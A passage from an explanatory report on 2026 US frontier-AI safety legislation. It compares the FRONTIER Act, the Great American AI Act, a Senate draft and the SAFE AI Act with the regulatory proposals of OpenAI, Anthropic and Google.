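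New York and Illinois took much of their laws from California's, so the three should not count as separate successes for the companies. The parts that make the frameworks enforceable, such as fines, incident reports and the Illinois audits, did not come from ordinary company practice. Companies can therefore influence the form of a law that still imposes duties they had never taken on voluntarily.

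### A draft order for an industry regulator

None of the federal proposals of 2026, whether from Congress or the White House, appears to have become law by early December. Claims Journal reported on 20 July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator similar to FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, and that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it.

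Google proposed its FARO on 25 June, and Hassabis published his plan only six days before the report. If Bessent's plan had already reached Wiles, work on it probably began before Hassabis's essay appeared. But Hassabis had spent months promoting the idea privately, so officials could have heard it from him earlier.

Bessent may also have chosen FINRA as a model because he spent his career in finance, and the plan was partly meant to satisfy Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks. The new regulator would have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, whereas Google had suggested the departments of Commerce, Treasury or Energy. The companies' influence on the agenda is clearer, since officials were responding to complaints about the improvised restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

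A draft executive order then circulated inside the administration. It called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies producing the most advanced models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The order would have met Google's main request, but it stalled in August. It is uncertain whether it would also have included Hassabis's compulsory test, since in July officials had not made clear what assessments they wanted or who would pay for them.

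### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June, two days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. At 269 pages, the draft is too long to have been written in two days from the published blueprint, although its drafters may have talked to OpenAI beforehand.

*Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes a permanent CAISI with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and the power to pay technical experts above the usual government scale. These provisions overlap substantially with OpenAI's requests for permanence, funding and faster hiring. But many companies and safety groups had already asked for a permanent institute in 2024. Obernolte also put the idea into a separate bill, which the House science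 committee advanced on 25 June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

The draft omitted OpenAI's central request, a mandatory federal test before each major release. Instead, private organisations licensed by CAISI would audit large developers and judge whether their safety frameworks were adequate. Judging adequacy goes beyond the procedural audits OpenAI and Google proposed. Under the draft, these organisations could not be sued for losses caused by models they had audited, but developers could still face common-law claims.

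The draft federal framework would have given OpenAI and Google three years of preemption of state laws aimed at the development of AI models. Besides replacing the three frontier safety laws, Roll Call reported, it would displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

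### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised and much narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. In September, LegiScan listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The wording of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is good evidence that some of it came from Illinois and New York legislation. Its audit clause closely follows Illinois's, including the rules on the auditor's independence and pay and the 30-day deadline for publication. Its registration clause resembles New York's, down to the phrase "develop, deploy, or operate".

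The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors resemble the private certifiers in the first version of California's SB 813. Both texts would let officials withdraw an assessor's approval if its plan was materially misleading, if it lost its independence from the AI industry, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. The Act's most distinctive borrowed wording therefore probably came from Fathom, SB 813's sponsor, rather than from the frontier developers.

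The Act has three levels of duties. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic transparency reports and report serious incidents. A large developer must also publish a safety framework, register, and hire an auditor each year. At least every six months, a very large developer must have a licensed assessor judge whether its precautions are adequate. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, put about five companies in this top group.

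The commentary welcomed a new spending test because the June draft had based its heavier duties on revenue alone. In the new version, the framework and audit duties still apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue over three years, as well as $1 billion in AI spending, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell would be exempt. Officials could raise the Act's thresholds but not lower them, even as training becomes more efficient.

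The Act differs most clearly from the company blueprints in who sets the standards. A new under secretary of commerce would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could not comply just by following a weak framework. However, very large developers would have to take precautions that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Read literally, that standard could allow a considerable risk of disaster if a model was expected to produce enough economic growth.

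The bill also includes a power to block, which OpenAI had rejected and Anthropic had proposed six weeks earlier. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains how it would work:

1. An assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can also act without such a referral.
2. The secretary can issue a provisional order that restricts a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first.
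3. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. Renewing it needs a fresh finding.
4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

Anthropic's June framework had suggested a temporary restriction and a fast appeal, so it may have influenced the Act. But the sponsors could also have drawn on critics of that month's export controls, who wanted published standards and a proper procedure. The Act would let the secretary move immediately, whereas Anthropic's later draft bill would have made the government go to court first.

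The emergency power would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This only partly answers the developers' complaint about improvised restrictions, because an official who cited another reason, such as an ordinary cybersecurity concern, might still use export controls.

Outside criticism appears to have changed the bill too. The June draft would have displaced state laws on AI development generally, while the FRONTIER Act displaces only new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, credited the sponsors with improving the bill after "substantial engagement and feedback". The narrower clause also fits OpenAI's June request to displace only state rules on the same frontier risks, but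 Purser's statement makes the critics' influence better documented than OpenAI's.

Some company proposals resemble legislation for reasons other than company influence. OpenAI endorsed the Act's outside assessments in September, two months after the sponsors had written them, so its endorsement cannot explain their inclusion. In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic representative, wanted to add rules on keeping models contained. Three days earlier, OpenAI had asked California for rules on models in development, but the attack on Hugging Face had prompted both proposals.

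### The Senate draft and the SAFE AI Act

In September senators were negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan named the negotiators as Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill might let the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

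None of the main company blueprints of 2026 proposes such a duty. SB 1047's requirement of reasonable care is a closer precedent. But the draft would let the government block unsafe models, as Anthropic wanted, and would override state AI laws, as its rivals OpenAI and Google wanted. The negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts, which is closer to OpenAI's testing plan than to the private assessors in the House bill.

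On 19 November three House members, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline for another bill, the SAFE AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would include safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stronger rules. This rejects the preemption OpenAI and Google want. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's text, which gives companies and their critics another chance to influence it.

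The table shows which company requests appear in the four congressional proposals. The Senate column relies on press reports, and the last column on the sponsors' announcement.

| Company request | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google) | Included | Included, with federal minimum standards | Not reported | Included |
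| Compulsory federal test before release (OpenAI) | Absent | Absent | Disputed | Not mentioned |
| Confidential audit reports (Google) | Apparently included | Rejected | Not reported | Not mentioned |
| Industry-funded regulator (Google) | Absent | Absent | Not reported | Not mentioned |
| Power to block (Anthropic) | Absent | Included, for emergencies | Included | Included, for emergencies |
| Federal law in place of state law (OpenAI, Google) | Included, for three years | Included, more narrowly | Included | Rejected |

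The request that governments require developers to publish frameworks has made the most progress, and it is the closest to what companies already do. Congress has been much less interested in the new institutions that individual companies designed.

### The demand that government set the standards

While talks continued in the Senate, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to its leaders on 16 September. The letter's signatories range from Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute to the conservative Institute for Family Studies (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, also signed.

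They wanted any federal law to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. They also wanted mandatory independent evaluations of models before release or internal use, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They based this on the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, and argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow.

The FRONTIER Act meets the demand on standards better than any company blueprint except perhaps Hassabis's, because officials would write the minimum requirements. It only partly meets the demand on evaluation, because its assessments recur on a schedule and don't have to happen before each release. It does not meet the demand on state law. The SAFE AI Act outline, released two months after the letter, was the first of these federal proposals to openly adopt the coalition's position on state law. But many signatories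 had opposed preemption long before the letter, so the letter may have had little influence on the outline's position.

The groups also disagree with the House bill about where evaluators will come from. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should do the checking at first, because a market of independent private assessors does not yet exist. Approved private bodies could take over gradually. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the duty to hire an assessor begins a year after the government licenses the first one able to take on a client. If no organisation qualified, even the largest developers would never have to be assessed.
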